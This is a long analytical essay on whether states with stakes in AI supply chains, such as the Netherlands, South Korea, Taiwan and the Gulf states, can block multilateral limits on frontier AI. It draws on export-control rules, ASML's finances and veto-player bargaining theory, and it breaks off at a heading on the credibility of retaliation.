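# Whether States with Stakes in AI Supply Chains Can Block Multilateral Restrictions on Frontier AI

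## What counts as a restriction on frontier AI and how a state can block one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the large-scale training that produces them. A multilateral restriction is a limit that three or more states adopt together on developing, supplying or using frontier AI, whether by treaty, coordinated national law or declaration. A deal between two states raises the same issues if they expect others to join.

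A multilateral restriction on frontier AI usually needs the cooperation of states that stand to lose from it. Supplier states are the few countries whose firms provide the chips, chipmaking tools, memory, minerals and cloud capacity that frontier AI depends on, and many of them gain revenue or influence from the trade. Developer states, currently mainly the United States and China, are home to the firms that train the models. The United States is both a supplier and a developer. A state's ability to block a restriction depends a good deal on what the restriction covers and whose consent it needs.

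### From chip tools to finished models

Frontier models run on chips made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the newest generation of these machines, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). An older generation uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Chip factories use these machines to make processors designed by companies such as Nvidia, and other specialised firms supply the memory that sits beside the processor.

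A chokepoint is an input with few suppliers, no close substitute and high barriers to entry, and AI hardware has several. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports one to three manufacturers worldwide for many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 for each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export controls.

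Cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of the chips in data centres, which need large power supplies. Developers train their models there. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which an automated process adjusts, often for months, until the model performs well. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is a rough measure of scale. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. Regulators like the measure because a developer can state it before training begins, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after training it.

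A developer can supply the finished model to users abroad in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access through the cloud, which it can later cut off. Or it can release the weights as a file, and then anyone with enough chips can run the model and no government can recall it. A company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in somebody else's data centre abroad, an arrangement lawyers call remote access.

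### Four kinds of restriction

Measures described as restrictions on AI differ mainly in whom they burden. Export controls on AI inputs burden foreign buyers and the exporting state's own firms. A mutual limit on training burdens the states that adopt it. Rules on military use bind armed forces but don't restrict commercial development, and non-binding declarations impose no obligations.

Input controls exist and are growing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced the newest, a US rule on remote access, in November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre in the world that will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access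 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the requirement if their owner starts renting them to such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because the United States adopted this rule alone, it is an extraterritorial control (a national rule that claims authority over conduct or goods abroad) and not a multilateral restriction. The controls on chipmaking tools for China come closer to being multilateral, since they rest on parallel national measures by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

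Input controls can also cover models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. It left close allies almost unrestricted, capped most other countries' imports of advanced chips, and limited where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

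Mutual limits on training exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-4's training run was twenty times the size the ban would allow. The coalition would also forbid anyone from holding more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

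This proposal and the US rule set very different thresholds, which can be compared by converting the US one into training compute. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operand. At 8-bit precision, the US threshold of 12 million units comes to 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. If half of that capacity does useful work, a cluster of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, but needs more than four years to reach 10^26, the scale at which Belfield placed the largest runs of 2024. So a Chinese company renting just under the US threshold could still carry out runs that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, though not a frontier run in any reasonable time. US officials want to keep rivals behind, while Scher and colleagues want everyone to stop.

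As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding multilateral limit on AI training. The closest is probably the European Union's AI Act, which binds 27 states and uses training compute to decide which models face extra scrutiny. It attaches duties to large models but doesn't limit their size. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue whose stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to texts from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). In November, the two presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which is at most a plan for rules, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China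 Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

International humanitarian law already applies to weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, but states have not agreed on a dedicated protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the US account; Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from a Chinese state-run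 paper, reports Xi calling more generally for AI to remain under human control.

Non-binding declarations are the easiest to produce. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call did not make testing mandatory anywhere. A declaration can still matter if governments later write its content into law, which is one reason a state might refuse to sign.

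### Five ways of blocking

A state that opposes a restriction can act inside or outside the negotiation, and most of its options do not require it to have a vote.

- It can cast a formal veto, that is, use a right under a body's rules to stop a decision by voting against it or withholding consent. The United States kept Palestine from full UN membership in 2024 with a single negative vote in the Security Council.
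- It can stay out of an agreement that cannot succeed without it, which makes it a holdout. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause on its own might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so China could defeat such a pause by simply carrying on.
- It can undercut the others by supplying the restricted good, or hosting the restricted activity, while they abstain. A country does this if it lets its data centres rent to Chinese companies the chips that American exporters may not sell them.
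- It can retaliate until the others give up. China could, for instance, hold back critical minerals until Washington relaxed its chip controls, and Head Topics' *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump Meet in Shenzhen to Stabilize Trade Relations* (2026) lists those two sets of controls as the contentious issues at the November summit.
- It can dilute the text or delay it. The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons ended with two more years of work on an instrument and no decision on whether it will be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

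A state that stays out of a restriction continues its own activity but may sell nothing to anyone, so it matters only if that activity is large enough to spoil the result. A state that undercuts the restriction can be small and have no AI developers, if it has land and electricity and is willing to host. That may be why the US Commerce Department paired its remote-access rule with a warning that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions. The department also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

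States can also block a restriction as a group. A veto coalition is a set of states that together can stop an agreement or make it ineffective, even if none of them has a formal veto. How much each member will risk depends on its outside option, which is what it can get if the negotiation fails, including by acting alone or with fewer partners.

### How decision rules change the weight of a refusal

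Under consensus, the chair declares a text adopted without a vote if no participant formally objects. A state that is merely unenthusiastic can stay silent. A single objector can stop the text, and because everyone knows this, much of an objector's influence comes earlier, during drafting. The conventional weapons talks work this way.

Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every member has to consent in a vote. Bodies differ on whether an abstention prevents unanimity. Every member of the Council of the League of Nations, fifteen states by 1936, could veto any matter of substance, which made agreement very hard to reach. The founders of the United Nations limited the Security Council veto to five permanent members, whose abstentions do not count as vetoes.

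A qualified majority requires some fixed share above half. If a body has *n* members and needs *q* votes in favour, then *n* − *q* + 1 members can block a measure by withholding their votes. The Security Council has such a rule in addition to the veto. It needs nine votes from its fifteen members, so any seven can stop a resolution even if all five permanent members support it. For most laws, the Council of the European Union needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, and a blocking minority must include at least four states. A single supplier state therefore needs allies to block a measure under a qualified majority rule.

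A single state can do almost nothing to stop a measure that needs only a simple majority, but the measure may not be binding. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and a month later the conference that could have opened those negotiations still worked by consensus.

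In the last arrangement, a self-selected group agrees among its own members and invites others afterwards, so it does not need outside consent. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November 2026. The Netherlands and Germany were expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration concerns the security of supply and does not restrict training, but no state outside the group could have prevented it. Scher and colleagues use the same principle in their proposal. The United States and China would form the initial executive council, which could respond quickly because only a small number of parties would have to approve changes.

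Rules that prevent a state from blocking an agreement by refusing it seem to involve a trade-off, because the resulting texts tend to bind either no states or only those that consent. In the second case, states that stay out can still undercut the restrictions or retaliate.

### When an objection counts as a successful block

A state's objection caused a restriction to fail only if the restriction would have been adopted and would have worked without the objection. The fact that the restriction failed after the state objected is not enough to show this.

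At the autonomous weapons conference, Russia obstructed tougher limits and drew out the talks, while the United States also opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relies on The Guardian. The American position might well have produced the same result even if Russia had not obstructed the talks. Under the test, neither state clearly blocked the mandate alone, though the two together plausibly did.

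The second part of the test matters because restrictions also fail when nobody objects to them. A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would also restrict some research. They expect that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A supplier state that refused to join such a limit could claim to have stopped it, even though the limit was already likely to fail.

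Nobody can observe what would have happened without a state's objection, so judging whether it blocked a restriction always relies on indirect evidence, such as earlier drafts, officials' accounts or similar restrictions that met less resistance. Blocking is also often a matter of degree, since a two-year delay may matter far more in AI than in a slow-moving field.

Besides profit, a state may object to a restriction because of concerns about sovereignty, development, foreign monopolies or security. The training limit that Scher and colleagues propose could raise sovereignty objections because it would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A poorer government could reasonably see Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement as a barrier to growth, since it would deny advanced chips to any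 state without an internationally certified system of AI regulation. Some states fear a monopoly held by others, and Carnegie Endowment analysts warned that if Washington kept advanced chips to itself, other countries would have a strong incentive to help China's chipmakers. American officials object to some limits on security grounds. Bessent, for example, called the US lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

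Governments can also be divided internally. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its remote-access rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule.

A state's motive for objecting affects what could change its mind. Compensation for lost sales might satisfy a supplier that objects because of revenue, but it would do little for a government that expects to depend on someone else's models. That government would more likely want guaranteed access to chips or a seat on the body that sets the limits.

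## Supply-chain data: which states hold what, and what a restriction would cost them

Market share is only a rough guide to the strength of a chokepoint. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) also considers how much switching would cost and how long a replacement would take.

Replacement time matters because a state that uses a chokepoint gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Even a state that holds nearly all of a market may therefore be able to use its position only once, or only until its customers build an alternative.

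### The chain, link by link

American firms design most of the processors that train frontier models. Nvidia is the largest, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. A competing design takes a few years to reach the market, and its buyers must then adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Designers everywhere also rely on American software to lay out circuits, and Washington has used its foreign direct product rule to restrict China's access to that software, as Liu notes.

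The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines and competes mainly with Canon and Nikon of Japan in DUV, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025. A chipmaker without EUV can still print some fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine, but this takes more steps and lowers the yield of working chips.

ASML's history gives some idea of how long a rival would need. It introduced its main EUV platform in 2013, shipped the first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, and traces its newest light source to 25 years of engineering. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reported that in October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low", while conceding that restrictions give Chinese firms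 more motivation. He was speaking to investors and had an obvious reason to reassure them, but the development times support his view.

ASML's EUV machines also depend on work done outside the Netherlands. Outside suppliers provide about 80% of ASML's bill of materials. Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany makes the optics, and ASML builds the light sources in California. Chipmakers also need Japanese equipment to coat each wafer with a light-sensitive layer before lithography. Tokyo Electron has 90% of the market for these coating machines and all of it for EUV, according to Effect (2025), a Dutch investors' magazine. Japan could therefore halt an EUV production line even though it makes no EUV machines. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead in much of the remaining equipment.

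Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but they make far fewer for outside customers. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so even the market leader, with government support, needed more than four years to reproduce part of its capacity abroad. Recent equipment sales show where chipmakers are adding capacity. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

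South Korea's share is so large because of memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. If South Korea withheld supply, Micron could not fill the gap quickly, because memory makers are already short of capacity. ASML expects its memory-related equipment sales to rise by about 75% in 2026.

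A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. Malaysia and Singapore are important in the simpler packaging and testing that ordinary chips need. Newcomers gain market share slowly. According to Liu, Vietnam aims to raise its share of global packaging and testing from 1% to 8% over ten years. An established packager could add capacity much faster.

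China's strongest position is in minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium. ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets, and the company began preparing for Chinese restrictions in early 2024. It reported that the rules China introduced in 2025 had no material effect on customers, but China suspended those rules for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States, so their effect was not fully tested. China also depends on other countries. According to Liu, China is the largest source of raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China.

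Data centres are easier to replace, because a developer can build one wherever it finds power, land and permission, often within one to three years. The United States hosts the most AI capacity. The Gulf states offer energy and capital, while Malaysia and Singapore offer sites close to Asian customers. Cloud services are harder to replace than data centres. Amazon and Microsoft together take 70 to 80% of British cloud revenue, and fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year, according to Sim and colleagues. That gives the United States some leverage over governments and businesses that already use American cloud services, but much less over a developer choosing where to train its next model.

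Investment capital has no chokepoint, because a developer that loses one investor can look for another. American technology companies and investors provide most of the capital, and Gulf sovereign funds have become large backers. Supplier firms also invest. ASML put €1.3 billion into the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 and holds about 11% of it.

Models come at the end of the supply chain. Sim and colleagues count 40 leading models produced by the United States by 2025, 15 by China and three by Europe. They estimate that the computing needed for training doubles about every five months, which leaves most states unable to develop a new frontier model. Using someone else's model is far easier. Several services let customers switch between models through a single interface, and models with public weights remain available in any case.

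| State | Main holdings | Share or rank | Nearest substitute | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, tools, cloud, capital, models | 40 leading models by 2025; most AI processor designs | Huawei chips; Chinese and open-weight models | 3–5 years for chips; about a year or less for models |
| China | Refined minerals, models | Most rare-earth refining, nearly all gallium; 15 leading models | Stockpiles; new refineries elsewhere | 2–5 years for refining, longer for mines |
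| Taiwan | Fabrication, advanced packaging | Nearly all leading AI processors | Samsung, Intel, TSMC's plants abroad | 5 years or more |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Two of the three main makers | Micron | 3–5 years |
| Japan | Coating tools, DUV lithography, chemicals | 90% of coating tools, 100% for EUV | None ready for EUV coating | 5 years or more for tools; less for chemicals |
| Netherlands | Lithography | 100% of EUV; leader in DUV | None for EUV; Canon and Nikon for some DUV | 10 years or more for EUV |
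| Germany | EUV optics, purified silicon | Only supplier of EUV optics | None for the optics | 10 years or more for optics |
| Gulf states | Data-centre sites, energy, capital | Large investors; small share of AI capacity | Other sites with spare power; other investors | 1–3 years for sites; months for capital |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Packaging and testing, data centres | Malaysia: over a tenth of packaging and testing | Taiwan, China, other South-East Asian states | 1–3 years |

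The times are estimates based on how long comparable projects have taken. They could be quite wrong, since only an actual cut-off would test them, and a desperate buyer with government money may move faster than a commercial one. They also assume the buyer can still purchase the other inputs. A country trying to replace TSMC without ASML's machines would need far longer than five years.

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Taiwan each control an input that no one could replace for years. A restriction that cuts off one of those inputs needs the consent of every state that controls it, but there are very few of them. The Gulf states, Malaysia and Singapore could withhold little that a developer couldn't find elsewhere. They matter mainly as places that could undercut a limit on training.

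### Why the size of a stake does not give its direction

A supplier with a great deal of money in AI will care about a restriction, but which side it takes depends on whose purchases the restriction stops, not on how much money is at stake.

A supplier barred from selling to one country loses that country's sales, minus whatever it can sell elsewhere. A cap on training reduces demand in every market at once, because developers who may not train larger models need fewer new chips, and chipmakers then need fewer tools and less memory. Some demand would remain, since developers would still buy chips to run existing models. A rule that shuts out competitors, such as a requirement that approved data centres contain no Chinese-made processors, memory or other hardware, can raise a supplier's sales.

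The table gives the likely effect on the Netherlands, which sells tools; South Korea, which sells memory; and the United Arab Emirates, which sells hosting. The signs are judgements about commercial interest alone.

| State | Ban on selling AI inputs to China | Strict global cap on training | Bar on Chinese hardware in approved data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Negative, but small while ASML has more orders than it can fill | Negative, probably larger | Slightly positive |
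| South Korea | Negative at first; could turn positive if it slows Chinese memory makers | Strongly negative | Positive |
| United Arab Emirates | Positive if Chinese firms rent there instead; negative if the ban covers renting | Negative, unless its sites win approval to host monitored training | Negative if it wants Chinese chips as a fallback; positive if it wins business from sites that use them |

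South Korea's first entry is the hardest to classify as a cost or a benefit. Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory to Chinese customers and run large factories in China, which a ban on chipmaking tools would gradually make obsolete. The same ban would hold back the Chinese firms most likely to take their customers. A government could reasonably reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it looks one year ahead or ten. For the Emirates, the effect depends on how the restriction is drafted. A ban on shipping chips to China sends Chinese customers to foreign data centres, whereas the American remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

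For the Netherlands, ASML's sales allow a rough comparison of the first two columns. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan and South Korea together bought 63% of its equipment and China bought 23%. Losing every Chinese order would therefore cost ASML about as much revenue as a 37% fall in Taiwanese and South Korean orders. A training cap as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose could plausibly cause a fall that large, because much of the current expansion in advanced chips and memory depends on AI. A cap set above the largest training runs now planned might cost ASML almost nothing. So if the Dutch government cared only about ASML's revenue, it would probably have more reason to resist a strict training cap than a complete ban on sales to China.

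ASML's stake in Mistral complicates this a little. A revaluation of the stake added about €510 million to ASML's profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A halt to AI development would presumably reduce the stake's value, but a cap that stopped only the largest American and Chinese developers would restrain Mistral's rivals and so raise it, even as ASML lost tool sales. Because the investment is small beside ASML's sales, the company would almost certainly care more about selling tools.

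### What losing China would cost ASML and the Netherlands

ASML publishes enough data to work through one case in detail, in which all its sales and servicing in China end. The MATCH Act, a US bill on chipmaking tools, would push the Dutch roughly that far.

ASML puts China's share of its total net sales at 29.1% in 2025, down from 36.1% in 2024. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives 33% of total sales for 2025. That figure is China's share of net system sales, which covers machines but not servicing and upgrades, as TrendForce reported from the company's earnings presentation.

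ASML had total net sales of €32.67 billion in 2025, with €24.47 billion from machines and €8.19 billion from servicing and upgrades, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. China accounted for 29.1% of the total (€9.5 billion) and 33% of machine sales (€8.1 billion). The difference, about €1.4 billion, is what Chinese customers paid for servicing and upgrades, or about 17% of ASML's worldwide revenue from that work. This lower share brings China's overall share down to 29%, so applying 33% to total sales overstates ASML's Chinese business by nearly €1.3 billion.

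Dutch GDP was about €1,180 billion in 2025, based on the sum of the four quarterly figures in Eurostat's *Gross Domestic Product for Netherlands* (2026). ASML's sales to China equalled 0.8% of that. This overstates the loss to the Dutch economy, because a large part of each machine comes from abroad and GDP counts only value added in the Netherlands (Statistics Netherlands, *Exports account for over half of economic growth*).

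A better estimate starts from gross profit, which is sales minus the direct cost of making and servicing the machines. ASML's gross margin in 2025 was 52.8%. If its Chinese business earned the average margin, it produced about €5.0 billion of gross profit, equal to 0.4% of Dutch GDP. Adding the wages of Dutch factory workers and the earnings of ASML's Dutch suppliers would raise this figure, while subtracting the value created by ASML's foreign offices would lower it. The loss to the Dutch economy is therefore probably between 0.4 and 0.8% of GDP. The economy grew by 1.6% in 2025, so the Netherlands would lose between a quarter and a half of one year's growth, and would then continue growing from a lower level.

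The same event would hurt ASML severely. Its operating income was €11.3 billion in 2025, and losing €5.0 billion of gross profit would cut that by 44% if research and administrative spending stayed the same. At the 2025 effective tax rate, ASML would pay about €0.9 billion less in tax, and the Dutch treasury would lose much of that revenue.

These calculations assume that ASML sells none of the affected machines to anyone else. That was reasonable for 2025, when demand for mainstream chips outside China was weak and Chinese customers drove most of ASML's non-EUV sales, but it is a poor assumption for the next two years. RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports that ASML now expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand. The shortage seems to include DUV as well as EUV, since ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines, the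 more advanced kind of DUV, from about 130 in 2026 by 30% in 2027. ASML could therefore sell a machine built for Shanghai to a factory in South Korea or Taiwan, perhaps after some adjustment.

Some Chinese customers buy older types of machine that no one else is waiting to buy. ASML would also lose the servicing revenue regardless of demand elsewhere, because it comes from machines already in Chinese factories. About 95% of the systems ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use. A ban on new sales alone would leave most of China's existing capacity running for years, so a ban on servicing may do more to limit Chinese chip production in the short run, even though servicing accounts for only about a seventh of the revenue.

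ASML's Chinese business has also shrunk less than its share of sales implies. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, but press reports again differ on which sales this covers. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) applies the figure to total sales, while Asianet Newsable applies it to machines only. If it covers total sales, which are forecast at €44 to 45 billion, China would bring in about €8.9 billion. If it covers only machines, China would bring in about €8.6 billion including servicing, assuming Chinese customers keep their 2025 share of servicing revenue and worldwide servicing continues at roughly its third-quarter rate. Either way, losing the Chinese business would cost ASML almost as many euros as it would have in 2025, but ASML's overall business has grown by more than a third and it has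 other customers waiting.

The cost of complying with a restriction on China therefore depends on the market. In a slump it is close to the full €9 billion or so. In a boom it could be a fraction of that, so governments that want Dutch cooperation would find it easiest to get then.

### Where a government's interest departs from its firm's

Almost any company would lobby hard against a loss of 44% of its operating income, but a government might accept a loss of 0.4 to 0.8% of GDP for a security reason it believed in, or in return for something else. The Dutch government has already accepted a loss of this kind by requiring licences for DUV immersion machines and, in January 2025, extending licensing to more measuring and inspection equipment. If it simply followed ASML's revenue, it would have taken neither step without outside pressure. Sales figures cannot show how much American pressure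 contributed.

Dutch ministers also have reasons to care about ASML beyond its share of GDP. The country's chip sector had a turnover of €46 billion in 2025, double the 2019 figure, and its workforce grew from 23,000 to 43,000 over the same period, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Semiconductor sector in the Netherlands was worth €46 billion in 2025*. *ASML vs Nokia* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, warns that the country's research spending depends heavily on a few firms, with ASML dominant among them. Damage to ASML would be concentrated in one region and would hurt much of the country's industrial research. The company might also respond by moving work abroad, which would cost the Netherlands more than the lost sales.

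A state that refuses a restriction also risks losses that sales by destination don't show. ASML needs American components, staff and licences, and US rules already limit what US persons may do for advanced Chinese factories, even when the equipment comes from elsewhere. If the Netherlands kept selling to China against Washington's wishes, the United States could make it hard for ASML to build its machines. If the Netherlands complied, China could respond by withholding minerals. Because both countries can retaliate, the Netherlands cannot freely use its EUV monopoly against either.

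Judging by market share and replacement time, Taiwan could damage frontier AI more than almost any other state by withholding its chips. But it relies on the United States for arms and political support against China, and chips are its most valuable export. Withholding them from American customers would endanger its security and much of its income, so a threat to do so would not be very credible. Taiwan could still refuse a demand that threatened both its security and its income, such as moving most of its advanced chip production abroad.

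## Theory: when a refusal stops an agreement and when it does not

Market shares and replacement times show how much damage a supplier could do by refusing to cooperate. Whether its refusal stops an agreement also depends on what the other states can do afterwards. Political scientists and economists have modelled this for decades, mostly in studies of legislatures, the UN Security Council and environmental treaties.

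### Veto players and the room for agreement

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines veto players as actors who must all agree before a policy can change. A constitution creates some, such as the US House and Senate, and coalition politics creates others, such as the parties in a governing coalition. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that could replace the existing one the "winset of the status quo". The winset tends to shrink as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their preferences, and more united internally. When it is very small, no large change is possible.

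Suppose states are negotiating how strict an AI restriction should be, on a scale from 0 (no limit, the status quo) to 10 (a complete halt). Each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. A state whose ideal is 2 accepts anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. States with ideals of 5 and 8 accept anything on the scale. If all three must agree, they can agree on anything up to 4. Adding a fourth state with an ideal of 6 does not change that range, but adding one with an ideal of 0.5 lowers the maximum to 1, and adding one that wants no limit rules out any restriction. On a single scale, the most reluctant state matters more than the number of states.

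The state that drafts the proposal also has some power. Before the fourth state arrives, a drafter with an ideal of 8 would propose 4 and a drafter with an ideal of 2 would propose 2. Once the fourth state, with an ideal of 0.5, has to agree, both would propose 1. Tsebelis concludes more generally that control of the agenda matters less as the range of possible changes narrows.

Real restrictions have several parts, and states object to different ones. South Korea has most to lose from a cap on training, while the United Arab Emirates would object to a ban on renting chips to Chinese firms. A draft with both measures gives both states a reason to refuse, but it also lets them trade concessions, which makes the result hard to predict. Tsebelis notes that voting over several issues at once rarely has a stable equilibrium, so he looks for the set of changes everyone would accept rather than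 a single outcome.

States without a veto do badly in some of these models. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) finds that when only some members of a bargaining committee have a veto, the others gain nothing from its decisions in any equilibrium. This is probably because anyone who needs their votes can turn to another non-veto member, so they underbid each other. Suppliers with close substitutes are in a similar position. A coalition looking for data-centre sites can play Malaysia off against Singapore, but it has no alternative to the Netherlands for EUV machines.

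Tsebelis identifies veto players from constitutions, but no document specifies whether the Netherlands has a veto over a US-led limit on AI training. In practice, it has one only if the other states need its participation and cannot pay or force it to join.

### Paying a supplier or going ahead without it

Suppose a restriction is worth 10 to a leading state but has no effect unless a supplier joins, and the supplier would lose 4 by joining. If the leader can't force it to join, the supplier will refuse unless it receives at least 4. The leader would pay up to 10, so a deal is possible, and the threat of refusal mostly affects how much the supplier is paid. Refusal stops the agreement if the leader has no way to pay, if the supplier doesn't trust the leader to keep paying, or if too many suppliers need payment. Three essential suppliers that each lose 4 would need at least 12 in total, which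 is more than the restriction is worth to the leader. Tsebelis leaves such payments out of his analysis, so it may overstate how often negotiations end in deadlock when payments are possible.

Now suppose the leader can impose the rule on the supplier's firms, as the United States can with its foreign direct product rule. Doing so lowers the leader's payoff by 2 and the supplier's by 5. The last row of the table adds retaliation, which lowers the leader's payoff by a further 9 and the supplier's by a further 3.

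| Outcome | Leader | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier joins without payment | 10 | −4 |
| Leader imposes the rule | 8 | −5 |
| Leader imposes the rule and supplier retaliates | −1 | −8 |

If we ignore retaliation at first, the supplier now compares joining with having the rule imposed on it. Joining with a transfer *t* gives it *t* − 4, which is better than −5 if *t* is above −1. The leader keeps 10 − *t*, which is better than the 8 it gets by imposing the rule if *t* is below 2. Any agreed transfer therefore lies between −1 and 2. The supplier will join without a transfer, and would even pay up to 1 to avoid having the rule imposed.

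The upper end of that range is the leader's cost of imposing the rule. The lower end is the supplier's cost of joining minus its cost under imposition. If imposition cost the supplier only 3, it would demand at least 1. A leader therefore gets cooperation most cheaply when acting alone would cost it little and the supplier a lot.

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this kind of influence go-it-alone power. The supplier was better off before anyone proposed the restriction, but the leader has ruled out a return to that situation. The supplier therefore signs and gets −4 rather than −5. Signing is voluntary in a sense, but it doesn't show that the supplier gains from the agreement.

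A formal veto can become less effective in the same way. Russia would have vetoed a Security Council resolution authorising NATO to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, but NATO carried out the campaign without one.

Leaders that could act alone often seek approval anyway. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that approval from a body whose members have varied preferences informs foreign governments and their publics about what the coercing state intends and what its policy will do, which affects how much they support it. An American chip restriction that the Dutch and Japanese governments endorse would presumably look less like a bid for commercial advantage. Losing foreign support is part of the leader's cost of 2, and it's why an objector may still win changes to the text.

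The supplier can also overestimate what it would cost the leader to impose the rule. If it believes the cost is 12 when it is really 2, it will hold out for a payment of 4 or more. The leader will then impose the rule, leaving itself with 8 and the supplier with −5. Both would have done better if the supplier had joined for a payment of 1, which would have left the leader with 9 and the supplier with −3. So a bluff or a misreading may lead to unilateral action even when a deal was available.

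How much imposition hurts each side depends partly on who controls the links between them. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for cases where a state exploits its control of a network's central nodes. A government with legal authority over a node can collect information about what passes through it or cut others off. Examples include the US government's control over the American components in ASML's machines and the Chinese government's control over refined minerals. The theory is more useful for identifying who has leverage than for predicting how long that leverage will last once customers start looking for alternatives.

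### When a threat of retaliation is credible

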